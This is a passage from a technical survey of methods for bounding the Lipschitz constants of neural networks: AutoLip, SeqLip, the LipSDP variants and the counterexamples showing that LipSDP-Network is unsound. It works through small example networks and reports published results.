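AutoLip's bound can depend on how the program divides the calculation into steps. If the program computes each of the test network's two layers as a matrix step, AutoLip gives √10 · √2 ≈ 4.47. If it computes the two neurons one at a time, their outputs have bounds 3 and 1, and AutoLip adds these at the final subtraction to give 4. Both results are at least twice the Lipschitz constant of 2, because AutoLip adds bounds even where the network subtracts.

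Luo and colleagues derived a bound for branching networks in 2026 and presented it as new, but their proof uses the same recursion as AutoLip. They also interpret the bound as a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of the Lipschitz constants along it. A network of ten residual blocks whose layers have norm 1 has 2¹⁰ paths that each contribute 1, so its bound is 1,024.

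Another NIPS reviewer noted that the experiments tested AutoLip only on sequential networks, where it equals the product bound. The paper's evidence for AutoLip on branching networks is the worked example above.

### SeqLip

SeqLip starts from the exact formula. For a chain of K linear layers with weight matrices M₁, …, M_K and an activation layer between each pair, the Lipschitz constant is the largest value over all inputs x of

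‖M_K · D_{K-1}(x) · … · D₁(x) · M₁‖,

where Dₖ(x) is the diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the k-th activation layer at x. The difficulty is that x determines all the slopes at once. SeqLip drops this link and lets every slope be any number between 0 and 1. The search now covers every combination of slopes that can occur, along with others that cannot, so its maximum is at least the Lipschitz constant.

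With free slopes a and b, the formula for the test network becomes |3a - b|. Its largest value is 3, at a = 1 and b = 0. No input produces this combination, but 3 is still the best bound obtainable from the weights alone.

With more than one hidden layer, the combined search quickly becomes too large. The maximum lies at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1, but a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons has 2⁶⁰ corners, about 10¹⁸. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, keep the slopes of all layers in one polynomial maximisation problem and bound its maximum from above. SeqLip instead splits the problem into one subproblem per activation layer.

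The cut goes through the weight matrices. The singular value decomposition writes each matrix as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. Applied to the left, Vᵀ picks out how much of the incoming vector lies along each direction, Σ stretches these amounts, and U sends them out along new directions. For three linear layers, SeqLip splits the middle Σ₂ into two equal factors, each with the square roots of the singular values on its diagonal. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, which gives the bound

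max ‖Σ₃ V₃ᵀ D₂ U₂ √Σ₂‖ · max ‖√Σ₂ V₂ᵀ D₁ U₁ Σ₁‖.

The first maximum is over only the slopes in D₂, and the second is over those in D₁. U₃ and V₁ᵀ are omitted because they do not affect the norm. For three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, this replaces one search over about 10¹⁸ combinations with three separate searches over about a million each.

The resulting bound never exceeds the product bound. Each factor is at most the largest entry of the stretching matrix on its left times the largest entry of the one on its right, and the two square roots from each middle layer multiply back to that layer's spectral norm. Cutting can loosen the bound, though, because the change coming out of one piece may not be the change that the next piece stretches most. A network with only two linear layers needs no cutting, so SeqLip solves the free-slope problem exactly, as it does on the test network.

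### How much misaligned layers can save

As the test network showed, the product bound is loose when the direction in which one layer's output changes most (the unit vector u) differs from the direction that the next layer stretches most (the unit vector v). An activation layer has little power to turn u into v, since it can shrink each coordinate or leave it alone but can never enlarge one or flip its sign. The best it can do is

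max over σ of |σ₁u₁v₁ + … + σₙuₙvₙ|,

which keeps the neurons where uⱼvⱼ is positive and drops those where it is negative, or the other way round, whichever gives the larger sum.

In the test network, u is (3, 1)/√10 and v is (1, -1)/√2. Their elementwise products are 0.67 and -0.22, so keeping the first neuron and dropping the second gives the largest alignment, 0.67. Multiplying the product bound of 4.47 by 0.67 gives the SeqLip bound of 3.

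This simple multiplication works because each matrix of the test network has only one nonzero singular value. In general the weaker singular directions also carry some of the change. Scaman and Virmaux proved that, for each activation layer, SeqLip saves at least the factor

√((1 - r - r′) · m + r + r′ + r · r′)

compared with the product bound. Here m is the square of the alignment, and r and r′ are the ratios of the second singular value to the first in the linear layers before and after the activation layer. If both ratios are 0, only the alignment itself remains.

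For random directions in a wide layer, the alignment tends to 1/π ≈ 0.32. If the coordinates of both vectors are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the absolute value of a coordinate has mean √(2/π), so the absolute value of a product of two coordinates has mean 2/π. Rescaling the vectors to unit length divides the sum of the products by approximately the layer width, so the absolute values of the products then sum to about 2/π. The positive products contribute about half of this, or 1/π. A network of five linear layers has four activation layers, so in this ideal case SeqLip's bound would be smaller than the product bound by a factor of π⁴ ≈ 97.

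The saving shrinks quickly as the second singular value grows. With random directions and the same ratio in both layers, the theorem gives the following factors per activation layer:

| Ratio of second to first singular value | Factor on the product bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 |

For singular value ratios above about 0.41, the theorem guarantees no improvement over the product bound, although SeqLip may still give one. Scaman and Virmaux tested the ideal case on artificial networks with 100 neurons per layer, random singular directions, a top singular value of 1 and all other singular values equal to r. The product bound of such a network is 1 at any depth. SeqLip's bound fell steadily with depth and matched the theoretical limit when r was small. They caution that the singular vectors of trained layers are not independent and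 that the ratios may not be small.

### Results on trained networks

The clearest experiment uses the two-input networks again. Each hidden layer has 20 neurons, few enough to run the exact version of SeqLip. Scaman and Virmaux trained the networks on 15,000 points from a random smooth function. The table also gives the largest Jacobian norm at any data point.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Data points |
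|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.0 |

SeqLip improved on the product bound in every case, by a factor that rose from 1.5 to 7.8. For the five-layer network the factor was 1.8, far from the ideal 97. For the ten-layer network it was about 1.26 per activation layer, compared with an ideal of 3.14. SeqLip's bound was still 144 times the grid-search value at ten layers, up from 3 times at four layers.

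One NIPS reviewer wondered whether worst-case inputs resemble real data. In these networks, the largest norm at a data point was between 59% and 95% of the worst case found by grid search. This is weak evidence for images, because 15,000 points cover a plane far more densely than any dataset covers the space of images.

Grid search was impossible for convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so Scaman and Virmaux looked for a lower bound with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local optimum. Gradient methods do not help because the Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region. For the upper bounds, they replaced the exact search in SeqLip with a heuristic, greedy SeqLip.

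| Linear layers | Product bound | Greedy SeqLip | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 108 |

The true constants may be well above the values in the last column. On the small networks, annealing fell well short of the maximum, finding 5.8 where the grid search found 17.1.

On AlexNet, the product bound was 36.2 million and greedy SeqLip gave 5.45 million. If the SeqLip figure were a proved bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.0000013. One reviewer thought SeqLip was a real step beyond multiplying norms but judged the gain small, since the product bound is probably too high by much more than a factor of ten. Another found the AlexNet value still too large. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether the estimate was still loose or AlexNet's Lipschitz constant really is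 that large.

### Why greedy SeqLip is not a certificate

SeqLip is a proved bound only if the search finds the true maximum for each activation layer. For a wide layer, this means maximising a convex function over a cube, the same kind of problem as in the hardness proof. Scaman and Virmaux tried every combination of slopes for layers of up to 20 neurons. The first hidden layer of their MNIST networks has 4,608 neurons, so they used gradient ascent, which starts from some choice of slopes and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the norm.

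Fazlyab and colleagues objected that this greedy algorithm may underestimate the Lipschitz constant. In the test network, for example, the ascent on |3a - b| might start at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. There 3a - b is -0.6, so lowering a and raising b increases its absolute value. The ascent stops at a local maximum, a = 0 and b = 1, where |3a - b| is 1. The true Lipschitz constant is 2, so a certified radius based on this estimate would be double the correct one. A random starting point in the square leads to this local maximum one time in six.

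Scaman and Virmaux compared the greedy search with the exact one wherever they could run both, and found errors of at most 1%. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, the greedy search gave 2,463.36 and the exact search gave 2,463.44. This is good evidence for small layers, but the comparison cannot be run on layers of thousands of neurons, the only ones for which the heuristic is needed.

For the large networks, Scaman and Virmaux take a second shortcut and keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer and their directions, because a full singular value decomposition takes too long. Discarding the others removes rows and columns from the matrices whose norms SeqLip maximises, which can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. An allowance for the discarded part, whose norm is the 201st singular value, could make up for this, but the algorithm does not include one.

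Both shortcuts lower the result, and the method doesn't bound by how much. The figures of 820,000 for the MNIST network and 5.45 million for AlexNet are therefore estimates. They may well exceed the true constants, given how loose SeqLip was on the small networks, but nobody has proved that they do. Scaman and Virmaux call the AlexNet figure an "upper bound approximation", but their MNIST table lists greedy SeqLip under upper bounds. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes SeqLip as producing certified global bounds, which is correct only for the exact search.

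The greedy search looks for a maximum and may stop short of it, so its result may be too low to be a valid bound. Fazlyab and colleagues instead use a semidefinite program to find a minimum among numbers that are all valid bounds. If that search ends early at a point that satisfies the matrix condition, the bound is looser but still valid.

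## LipSDP and its correction, 2019 and 2020

Fazlyab and colleagues named their method LipSDP. Its central idea comes from control theory, where engineers often have to prove that a feedback loop is stable even though one of its components is nonlinear. They write down an inequality that the component satisfies, rather than modelling it exactly, and prove stability for every component that satisfies the same inequality. LipSDP likewise describes activation functions by inequalities they satisfy, so any bound that follows from the inequalities holds for the network. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace slope restriction back to the problem of proving feedback loops stable in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*.

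### One hidden layer

In the network f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, φ applies the same activation function to every neuron. If two inputs differ by Δx, the inputs to the neurons differ by Δv = W₁Δx, because the bias b₁ cancels. If the neurons' outputs differ by Δy, the network's output differs by Δf = W₂Δy.

For a neuron whose activation function has slopes between α and β, Δy lies between αΔv and βΔv. The numbers Δy - αΔv and Δy - βΔv therefore have opposite signs, unless one of them is zero, and

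(Δy - αΔv) · (Δy - βΔv) ≤ 0.

For ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1, so this becomes Δy · (Δv - Δy) ≥ 0. Tanh has the same values. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, α is that factor. The formulas below use α = 0 and β = 1.

Now give each neuron a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0, multiply its inequality by 2tᵢ, and add up the results:

2t₁ · Δy₁(Δv₁ - Δy₁) + … + 2tₙ · Δyₙ(Δvₙ - Δyₙ) ≥ 0.

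LipSDP looks for a number ρ and a set of multipliers, collected on the diagonal of T, for which this matrix has no positive eigenvalue:

```
[  -ρI          W₁ᵀT       ]
[  TW₁     -2T + W₂ᵀW₂     ]
```

The matrix for the single neuron ReLU(3x) had the opposite signs, so the equivalent condition there was that no eigenvalue is negative.

If no eigenvalue is positive, multiplying the matrix from both sides by any vector gives zero or less. For the vector that stacks Δx on top of Δy, the result is

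(the sum above) + ‖Δf‖² - ρ‖Δx‖² ≤ 0.

The sum is never negative, so ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. The weights are fixed, so the matrix is linear in the unknowns ρ and T. Minimising ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, and a solver can find its global minimum.

The matrix condition covers every combination of Δx and Δy, including those that no network can produce, such as a neuron whose output falls while its input rises. For those combinations the sum can be negative, so ‖Δf‖² can exceed ρ‖Δx‖² without violating the condition. If all the multipliers were zero, the sum would always be zero and no value of ρ would satisfy the condition. If they are too large, the entries W₁ᵀT force ρ up. The solver finds the multipliers that give the smallest ρ.

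### The test network by hand

The test network has W₁ = (3, 1), written as a column, and W₂ = (1, -1). Its matrix is

```
[  -ρ       3t₁        t₂     ]
[  3t₁    1 - 2t₁      -1     ]
[  t₂       -1       1 - 2t₂  ]
```

With T = diag(1, 3) and ρ = 9, this becomes

```
[ -9    3    3 ]
[  3   -1   -1 ]
[  3   -1   -5 ]
```

Write a and b for the changes in the two neurons' outputs. Multiplying the matrix from both sides by (Δx, a, b) gives

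-(3Δx - a - b)² - 4b²,

which is minus a sum of squares and so is never positive. The bound is √9 = 3.

Once the multipliers are known, checking the result takes no solver. It is enough to expand the right-hand side of

9Δx² - (a - b)² = (3Δx - a - b)² + 4b² + 2·a(3Δx - a) + 6·b(Δx - b).

The last two terms are the slope restrictions of the two neurons, weighted by 2t₁ and 2t₂. No term on the right is negative, so |a - b|, the change in the output, is at most 3|Δx|. Equality holds when a = 3Δx and b = 0, that is, when only the first neuron is on. This happens in the copy of the network with the shifted bias, so no valid choice of multipliers can give a bound below 3.

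Now suppose that both neurons must share one multiplier. The program then uses only the sum of the two slope restrictions:

a(3Δx - a) + b(Δx - b) ≥ 0.

When Δx = 1, the points (a, b) that satisfy this inequality form a disc with the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 1) as a diameter. The separate restrictions allow only the rectangle with 0 ≤ a ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1, whose corners lie on the edge of the disc. The largest value of a - b in the rectangle is 3, at the corner (3, 0). In the disc it is 1 + √5 ≈ 3.24, at about (2.62, -0.62).

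At that point the second neuron's output falls by 0.62 while its input rises by 1, which no ReLU can do. Its slope-restriction term is -1, but the first neuron's is +1, so they sum to zero. A shared multiplier lets one neuron make up for another's violation. The solver's optimum is t ≈ 1.45 and ρ = 6 + 2√5 ≈ 10.47, and √ρ is again about 3.24.

### Two formulas for one input and one output

The same argument works for any network with one input, one output and one hidden layer. Let uᵢ be the input weight of neuron i and wᵢ its output weight. With a shared multiplier, the disc becomes a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to the vector u. Its centre is u/2 and its radius is ‖u‖/2. The output changes by the inner product of w and Δy, which is at most

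½ · ( ‖u‖·‖w‖ + |u₁w₁ + … + uₙwₙ| ).

When an SDP uses only one quadratic inequality, the S-lemma guarantees that it gives the tightest bound the inequality implies, so the SDP attains this value. The bound is the average of the two terms in the brackets, which are the product bound and the slope of the network when every neuron is on. For the test network, these are 4.47 and 2, so the bound is 3.24.

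Separate multipliers give a second formula. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, we can multiply a neuron's input weight by c and divide its output weight by c without changing the function. The rescaling multiplies the neuron's slope restriction by c², and a multiplier of its own can absorb that factor. Separate multipliers therefore achieve at least what the best rescaling followed by a shared multiplier would. The best rescaling makes each neuron's two weights equally large, which lowers ‖u‖·‖w‖ to the sum of the |uᵢwᵢ|. The bound becomes

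½ · ( |u₁w₁| + … + |uₙwₙ| + |u₁w₁ + … + uₙwₙ| ).

For the test network this is ½ · (4 + 2) = 3. The balanced version has input weights (√3, 1), and its best shared multiplier is 3. Undoing the rescaling divides the first neuron's multiplier by 3, which gives T = diag(1, 3).

The formula gives the sum of the positive products uᵢwᵢ or the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, whichever is larger. This is also the steepest slope that any activation pattern produces, so no choice of multipliers can give a tighter bound. SeqLip's exact search finds the same number by trying the patterns.

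Kuang and colleagues use a two-neuron function of the same shape, with general weights, to show how restricting the slopes tightens the bound. With the test network's weights, slopes anywhere between -1 and 1 give a bound of 3 + 1 = 4. Slopes between 0 and 1 lower it to 3, and if every slope were exactly 1, the constant would be 3 - 1 = 2.

### More hidden layers

For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues keep all layers in one program instead of cutting the network between them, as SeqLip does. They stack the changes at every layer into one long vector and add up the slope restrictions of all the neurons. With two hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, the matrix is

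```
[  -ρI       W₁ᵀT₁          0          ]
[  T₁W₁     -2T₁          W₂ᵀT₂        ]
[   0        T₂W₂     -2T₂ + W₃ᵀW₃     ]
```

The proof does not change. Multiplying from both sides by the stacked vector again gives the weighted slope restrictions plus ‖Δf‖² - ρ‖Δx‖².

The function ReLU(ReLU(3x)) is the smallest example. Let a and b be the changes after the inner and the outer ReLU. With both multipliers equal to 1 and ρ = 9,

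9Δx² - b² = (3Δx - a)² + (a - b)² + 2·a(3Δx - a) + 2·b(a - b),

so the bound is 3, which is exact. The intermediate change a drops out because the second neuron's input is the first neuron's output.

The corners of the matrix are zero because each layer receives input only from the layer before it. Later solvers use this pattern to handle larger networks.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, rederive the stacked matrix by writing one inequality for each neuron, and note that this form also allows skip connections. They use it to bound the effect of input changes whose coordinates are all at most 1 in absolute value, by adding the inequality (Δxⱼ)² ≤ 1 for each input coordinate, with its own multiplier.

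Fazlyab and colleagues had suggested converting the Euclidean bound instead, which multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, or 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Wang and colleagues consider such conversions too loose to be useful. For an eight-layer MNIST network, their direct program gave a bound of 8,327 for one output, compared with 82 million for the product of the layers' norms. The largest gradient at 200,000 random inputs was 1,131, so the true constant is at least that large.

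### Three variants and splitting

Solver time depends on the number of unknowns, so Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP with different numbers of multipliers. The last column gives the number of multipliers for a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Variant | Multipliers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Layer | one per layer | 5 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | one per neuron | 500 |
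| LipSDP-Network | one per neuron and one per pair of neurons | 125,250 |

The derivation above gives LipSDP-Neuron when each neuron has its own multiplier, and LipSDP-Layer with the shared multiplier. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for inequalities that link two neurons, but those inequalities turned out to be false.

LipSDP-Layer can be arbitrarily loose on networks with badly scaled weights. Writing ReLU(x) as ReLU(100x)/100 in the test network changes the weights to (3, 100) and (1, -0.01) but leaves the function unchanged. LipSDP-Layer's bound rises from 3.24 to 51, while LipSDP-Neuron's bound is still 3.

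Much of LipSDP-Neuron's advantage over the product bound may come from this ability to rescale. Kuang and colleagues tested this on a three-layer ReLU network, 100 neurons wide, trained on MNIST. The product bound was 26.8. Optimising the rescaling to minimise this bound lowered it to 21.9 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE, a faster successor of LipSDP, gave 17.9 in almost five minutes. Rescaling alone thus gave 54% of ECLipsE's improvement over the product bound. On networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, the gap between the rescaled bound and ECLipsE's almost vanished.

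A user can also split a deep network into blocks of a few layers, run LipSDP on each block and multiply the resulting bounds. The blocks share no weights, so the programs can run in parallel. But LipSDP then ignores how the layers on either side of each cut fit together, which loosens the overall bound, and multiplication compounds the looseness.

### Accuracy and running time in 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer with CPLip and the greedy version of SeqLip on MNIST networks that had five hidden layers and a test accuracy above 97%. CPLip is their name for the method from *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019).

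Combettes and Pesquet start from the identity ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. In a network with one hidden layer, this splits the output into a linear half and a half that contains absolute values. Taking an absolute value never increases distances, so the Lipschitz constant is at most

½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

For the test network this is 3.24, the same as LipSDP-Layer. With two hidden layers the identity applies twice and gives four terms, each with weight ¼. The number of terms doubles with each additional hidden layer, so the method needs 32 terms for five hidden layers and more than a trillion for 40.

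LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than CPLip and SeqLip on the MNIST networks. On a 100-layer network with random weights, split into blocks of six layers, its bound differed from the product bound by a factor of more than 10²⁰, according to Kuang and colleagues' reading of the published plot.

The running times below come from a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory. For the networks with many layers, Fazlyab and colleagues ran LipSDP on blocks of five layers.

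| Hidden layers | Neurons in total | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 1 | 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 1 | 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |
| 50, split | 5,000 | 87 s | 26 s |
| 500, split | 50,000 | 708 s | 216 s |

Doubling a single layer from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons made LipSDP-Neuron about seven times slower. A 50,000-neuron network took no longer than a single layer of 3,000 because it was split into 100 programs of at most 500 neurons each. Splitting is fast, but the resulting bound is the product of the 100 programs' bounds. These running times are now only of historical interest.

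In the experiments, MNIST networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had lower LipSDP bounds than normally trained networks. Training against stronger attacks lowered the bounds further and also reduced test accuracy. Networks with leaky ReLU had larger bounds than otherwise identical networks with ReLU.

### The "naive lower bound"

Fazlyab and colleagues judged how close LipSDP came to the true Lipschitz constants by comparing its bounds with the norm of the product of the weight matrices, ‖W_K · … · W₁‖, which they called the naive lower bound. LipSDP-Neuron's bounds on the MNIST networks were close to this norm, so the team concluded that they almost equaled the true constants.

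But the norm of the multiplied weights is not always a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. It is the norm of the Jacobian when every neuron is on, and there may be no input that turns them all on. For example, the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x)

has input weights (1, -1) and output weights (1, -1), so its multiplied weights give 1·1 + (-1)·(-1) = 2. Yet f(x) = x, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The two neurons are never on together. LipSDP-Neuron also gives 2 for this network, so the bound and the supposed lower bound agree exactly, and both are twice the true constant.

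Combettes and Pesquet correctly state that the norm of the multiplied weights is at most the largest norm over all activation patterns, including patterns that no input produces. In random networks with three weight matrices, the norm of the multiplied weights averaged 37% of the product bound and the largest norm over activation patterns averaged 45%, while their own formula gave 67%. If no weight is negative, the largest norm occurs when every neuron is on, so the norm of the multiplied weights is a Lipschitz bound.

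The LipSDP-Neuron bound, in turn, can never be smaller than the value for the worst activation pattern, because suitable biases can make any pattern occur and the bound has to hold for all biases. The worst-pattern value therefore lies between the two numbers that Fazlyab and colleagues compared. These were close, so the LipSDP-Neuron bound was near the best one provable from the weights of those MNIST networks alone. The comparison does not show how far the true constants are below that best bound.

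### The counterexamples

LipSDP-Network was meant to be the most accurate of the three variants. It starts from a true observation. Every neuron has the same activation function, so at any one input the points (vᵢ, yᵢ) and (vⱼ, yⱼ) of two neurons lie on the same graph, and the line between them has a slope between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues then assumed that the same holds for the changes between two inputs:

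(Δyᵢ - Δyⱼ) · ((Δvᵢ - Δvⱼ) - (Δyᵢ - Δyⱼ)) ≥ 0.

They gave each pair of neurons a multiplier for this inequality, which puts entries off the diagonal of T.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed with a two-neuron network that the resulting bounds can be false. The network uses tanh and has input weights (-1, -1), biases (-1, 1), output weights (-1, 1) and a final bias of -0.5. This works out to

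f(x) = tanh(x + 1) - tanh(x - 1) - 0.5,

which stays within 0.085 of the cosine function between -π/2 and π/2. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore about 1 (the steepest slope is 0.93). LipSDP-Network nevertheless certifies any positive number, however small, as a Lipschitz bound.

The two neurons have the same input weight, so Δv₁ = Δv₂ for any two inputs. The pair inequality then reduces to -(Δy₁ - Δy₂)² ≥ 0, which holds only if Δy₁ = Δy₂. The output layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, so the inequality implies that the network's output can never change.

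Between x = -2 and x = 0, the inputs of both neurons fall by 2. The first neuron's output falls by 1.52, because its input crosses the steep middle of the tanh curve. The second neuron's output falls by only 0.23, because its input stays on the flat part. The network's output rises by 1.29 over a distance of 2, so no Lipschitz bound below 0.64 can be correct.

Pauli and colleagues also tested the pair inequality directly on two ReLU neurons. The neurons' inputs move from (-1.5, 0) to (0, 1), and their outputs from (0, 0) to (0, 1). So Δv₁ - Δv₂ = 1.5 - 1 = 0.5 and Δy₁ - Δy₂ = 0 - 1 = -1. With the factor of 2 from the matrix, the left-hand side is

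2 · (-1) · (0.5 + 1) = -3.

The paper prints -2, which seems to be a slip. Either value refutes the inequality, since it should never be negative.

The test network leads to the same conclusion. If the multiplier of the pair is 1, the others are 0, and ρ is 4, the matrix condition becomes -(2Δx - a + b)² ≤ 0, which is always true. LipSDP-Network therefore certifies a bound of 2, which is the test network's Lipschitz constant. But the program ignores biases, so it also certifies 2 for the copy with the shifted bias. That bound is wrong, because the copy's output rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1.

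Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the bounds from the full set of multipliers almost coincided with the naive lower bound, and took this as a sign of accuracy. These examples call that inference into question, because LipSDP-Network gives exactly the norm of the multiplied weights for both the tanh network (0) and the shifted network (2), and both values are below the true constants.

### Where the proof went wrong

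To get from one input to changes between two inputs, the original proof defines a shifted function for each neuron, which gives the change in the output when the input moves by δ from its starting value v:

φ(v + δ) - φ(v).

Each shifted function is zero at δ = 0 and has slopes between 0 and 1. The proof then applies the pair inequality, which requires both neurons to have the same function. But two neurons usually start from different values of v, so their shifted functions differ. The points (Δvᵢ, Δyᵢ) and (Δvⱼ, Δyⱼ) lie on two different graphs, and the line between them can have any slope. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) gives this explanation and adds that control theorists had introduced such multipliers for systems in which the same nonlinearity appears several times. In those systems, the multipliers are valid for the nonlinearities themselves, but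 not for changes between two inputs.

The error doesn't affect the other two variants, because a diagonal T compares each neuron only with itself. The same paper has a short proof. For any two inputs, each Δyᵢ equals sᵢΔvᵢ for some slope sᵢ between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum of the slope restrictions is

2t₁ · s₁(1 - s₁) · Δv₁² + … + 2tₙ · sₙ(1 - sₙ) · Δvₙ²,

in which every term is non-negative. LipSDP-Layer is the special case in which all the tᵢ within a layer are equal. The MNIST comparison with SeqLip and CPLip used only these two variants, and so did the timings in the table, so those results stand. The original paper also has an experiment that links more and more random pairs among 100 neurons. Each added pair can only lower the computed value, and nothing proves that the lower values are still Lipschitz bounds.

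Wang and colleagues confirmed LipSDP-Neuron with a different derivation, for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In the search for the worst activation pattern, they replaced each neuron's on-or-off choice with a choice of unit vector, which gives an SDP whose maximum is at least as large. The dual of this SDP, a second program that bounds its maximum from above, is LipSDP-Neuron. The two programs gave the same values in experiments. Wang and colleagues also proved that the relaxation's value is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the value for the worst activation pattern. Improving on that factor is NP-hard for a closely related problem, so they saw the claim of a tighter variant as a hint that something was wrong.

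### Diagonal multipliers since 2020

Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem with T restricted to diagonal matrices with non-negative entries, which is now the standard form. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) adopts it explicitly to avoid the counterexamples. Xu and Sivaranjani use one such diagonal matrix per layer and let every neuron have its own slope interval. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still gives the theorem with the original set of multipliers and cites the disproved lemma, so anyone who implements it as printed may compute bounds that are too small.

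Some inequalities that link two neurons are in fact valid. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, proved that any two ReLU neurons satisfy

(Δv₁ - Δv₂)² + 2 · Δy₁ · Δy₂ ≥ 0.

If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, so do the output changes Δy₁ and Δy₂, and neither term is negative. If the signs differ, Δy₁ · Δy₂ is at least Δv₁ · Δv₂ because neither output changes by more than its input, so the left-hand side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂². In the ReLU check of Pauli and colleagues, the left-hand side is 0.25.

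Vahedi Noori and colleagues first conjectured that the diagonal multipliers capture every quadratic inequality that holds for changes in ReLU neurons. They then found that the full set gives a smaller Lipschitz bound on a simple network, which they call an academic example. Describing the full set exactly takes 4ⁿ matrix conditions for n neurons, or more than a million for ten neurons, so they suggest using subsets such as the inequality above.

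## How far the bounds lie from the true constant, from 2020

The pair inequalities of Vahedi Noori and colleagues can tighten LipSDP, but they cannot bring the test network's bound below 3. Like LipSDP's other inequalities, they do not depend on the biases, so the bound must also hold for the copy with the shifted bias. The bound exceeds the test network's true constant of 2 because it allows for an activation pattern (first neuron on, second neuron off) that no input to that network produces.

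LipSDP can exceed the constant even when unreachable patterns play no part. Take a network with two inputs and three neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + ReLU(w₃·x),

whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. The gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. One vector has length 1, any two add up to a vector of length 1, and all three cancel. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, and no pattern gives more. By symmetry, LipSDP-Neuron's best multipliers all equal some number t, and the matrix condition reduces to t ≥ 3/2 and ρ ≥ 3t/4. The smallest ρ is 9/8, so the bound is √(9/8) ≈ 1.06. The extra 6% is the price of replacing a search over patterns with a semidefinite program.

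Splitting a network also loosens the bound. Cutting the test network after its ReLU layer returns the bound to the product bound of 4.47, even if a method computes the Lipschitz constant of each half exactly.

These losses differ greatly in size. Wang and colleagues proved that the SDP adds at most 25% to the bound for a network with one hidden layer and one output. A user with enough compute can avoid the loss from splitting by solving one program for the whole network. The loss from unreachable patterns can be arbitrarily large.

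### How much the biases can change

Kuang and colleagues prove this with networks whose true constant swings between extremes as only the biases change. Their ReLU example has one input, one output and an even number d of neurons. All the input weights are 1, and the output weights alternate between -1 and 1:

f(x) = -ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) - … + ReLU(x + b_d).

The two weight matrices each have spectral norm √d, so the product bound is d. If every bias is 1, neighbouring neurons cancel and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and -1, only the neurons with output weight -1 are active between x = -1 and x = 1, so the slope there is -d/2 and the constant is d/2.

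LipSDP-Neuron gives d/2 for both sets of biases, by the formula for networks with one input and one output. With 100 neurons, the product bound is 100 and LipSDP's bound is 50. The true Lipschitz constant is 0 with the first set of biases, which makes the network constant, and 50 with the second.

The tanh version has m pairs of neurons and computes m·(tanh(x) - tanh(x + t)). The pairs cancel at t = 0, but at t = 1 the slope at x = 0 is m·tanh²(1), or about 0.58m. For sine, 2d neurons with equal biases have a combined slope of 2d, but they cancel completely if neighbouring biases differ by π. Kuang and colleagues conclude that a method that ignores biases may overestimate the constant by a factor of order d per layer with ReLU or tanh, and by an infinite factor with sine. But the constant also reaches 0 in their ReLU and tanh examples, so the ratio is unbounded there too.

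This cancellation is possible because the activation has a linear layer on each side. Kuang and colleagues also show that the product bound is exact for a single generic square linear layer followed by an activation layer. In that case, some input puts every neuron at the steepest point of its activation function at once, and the norm of the Jacobian there equals the bound.

Depth creates further unreachable patterns. In the two-step network

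y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(-1000y),

y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the constant is 0. The product bound is a million. A large positive bias on the second neuron would let both neurons be on together, with a slope of minus a million, so no method that ignores biases can certify less than that.

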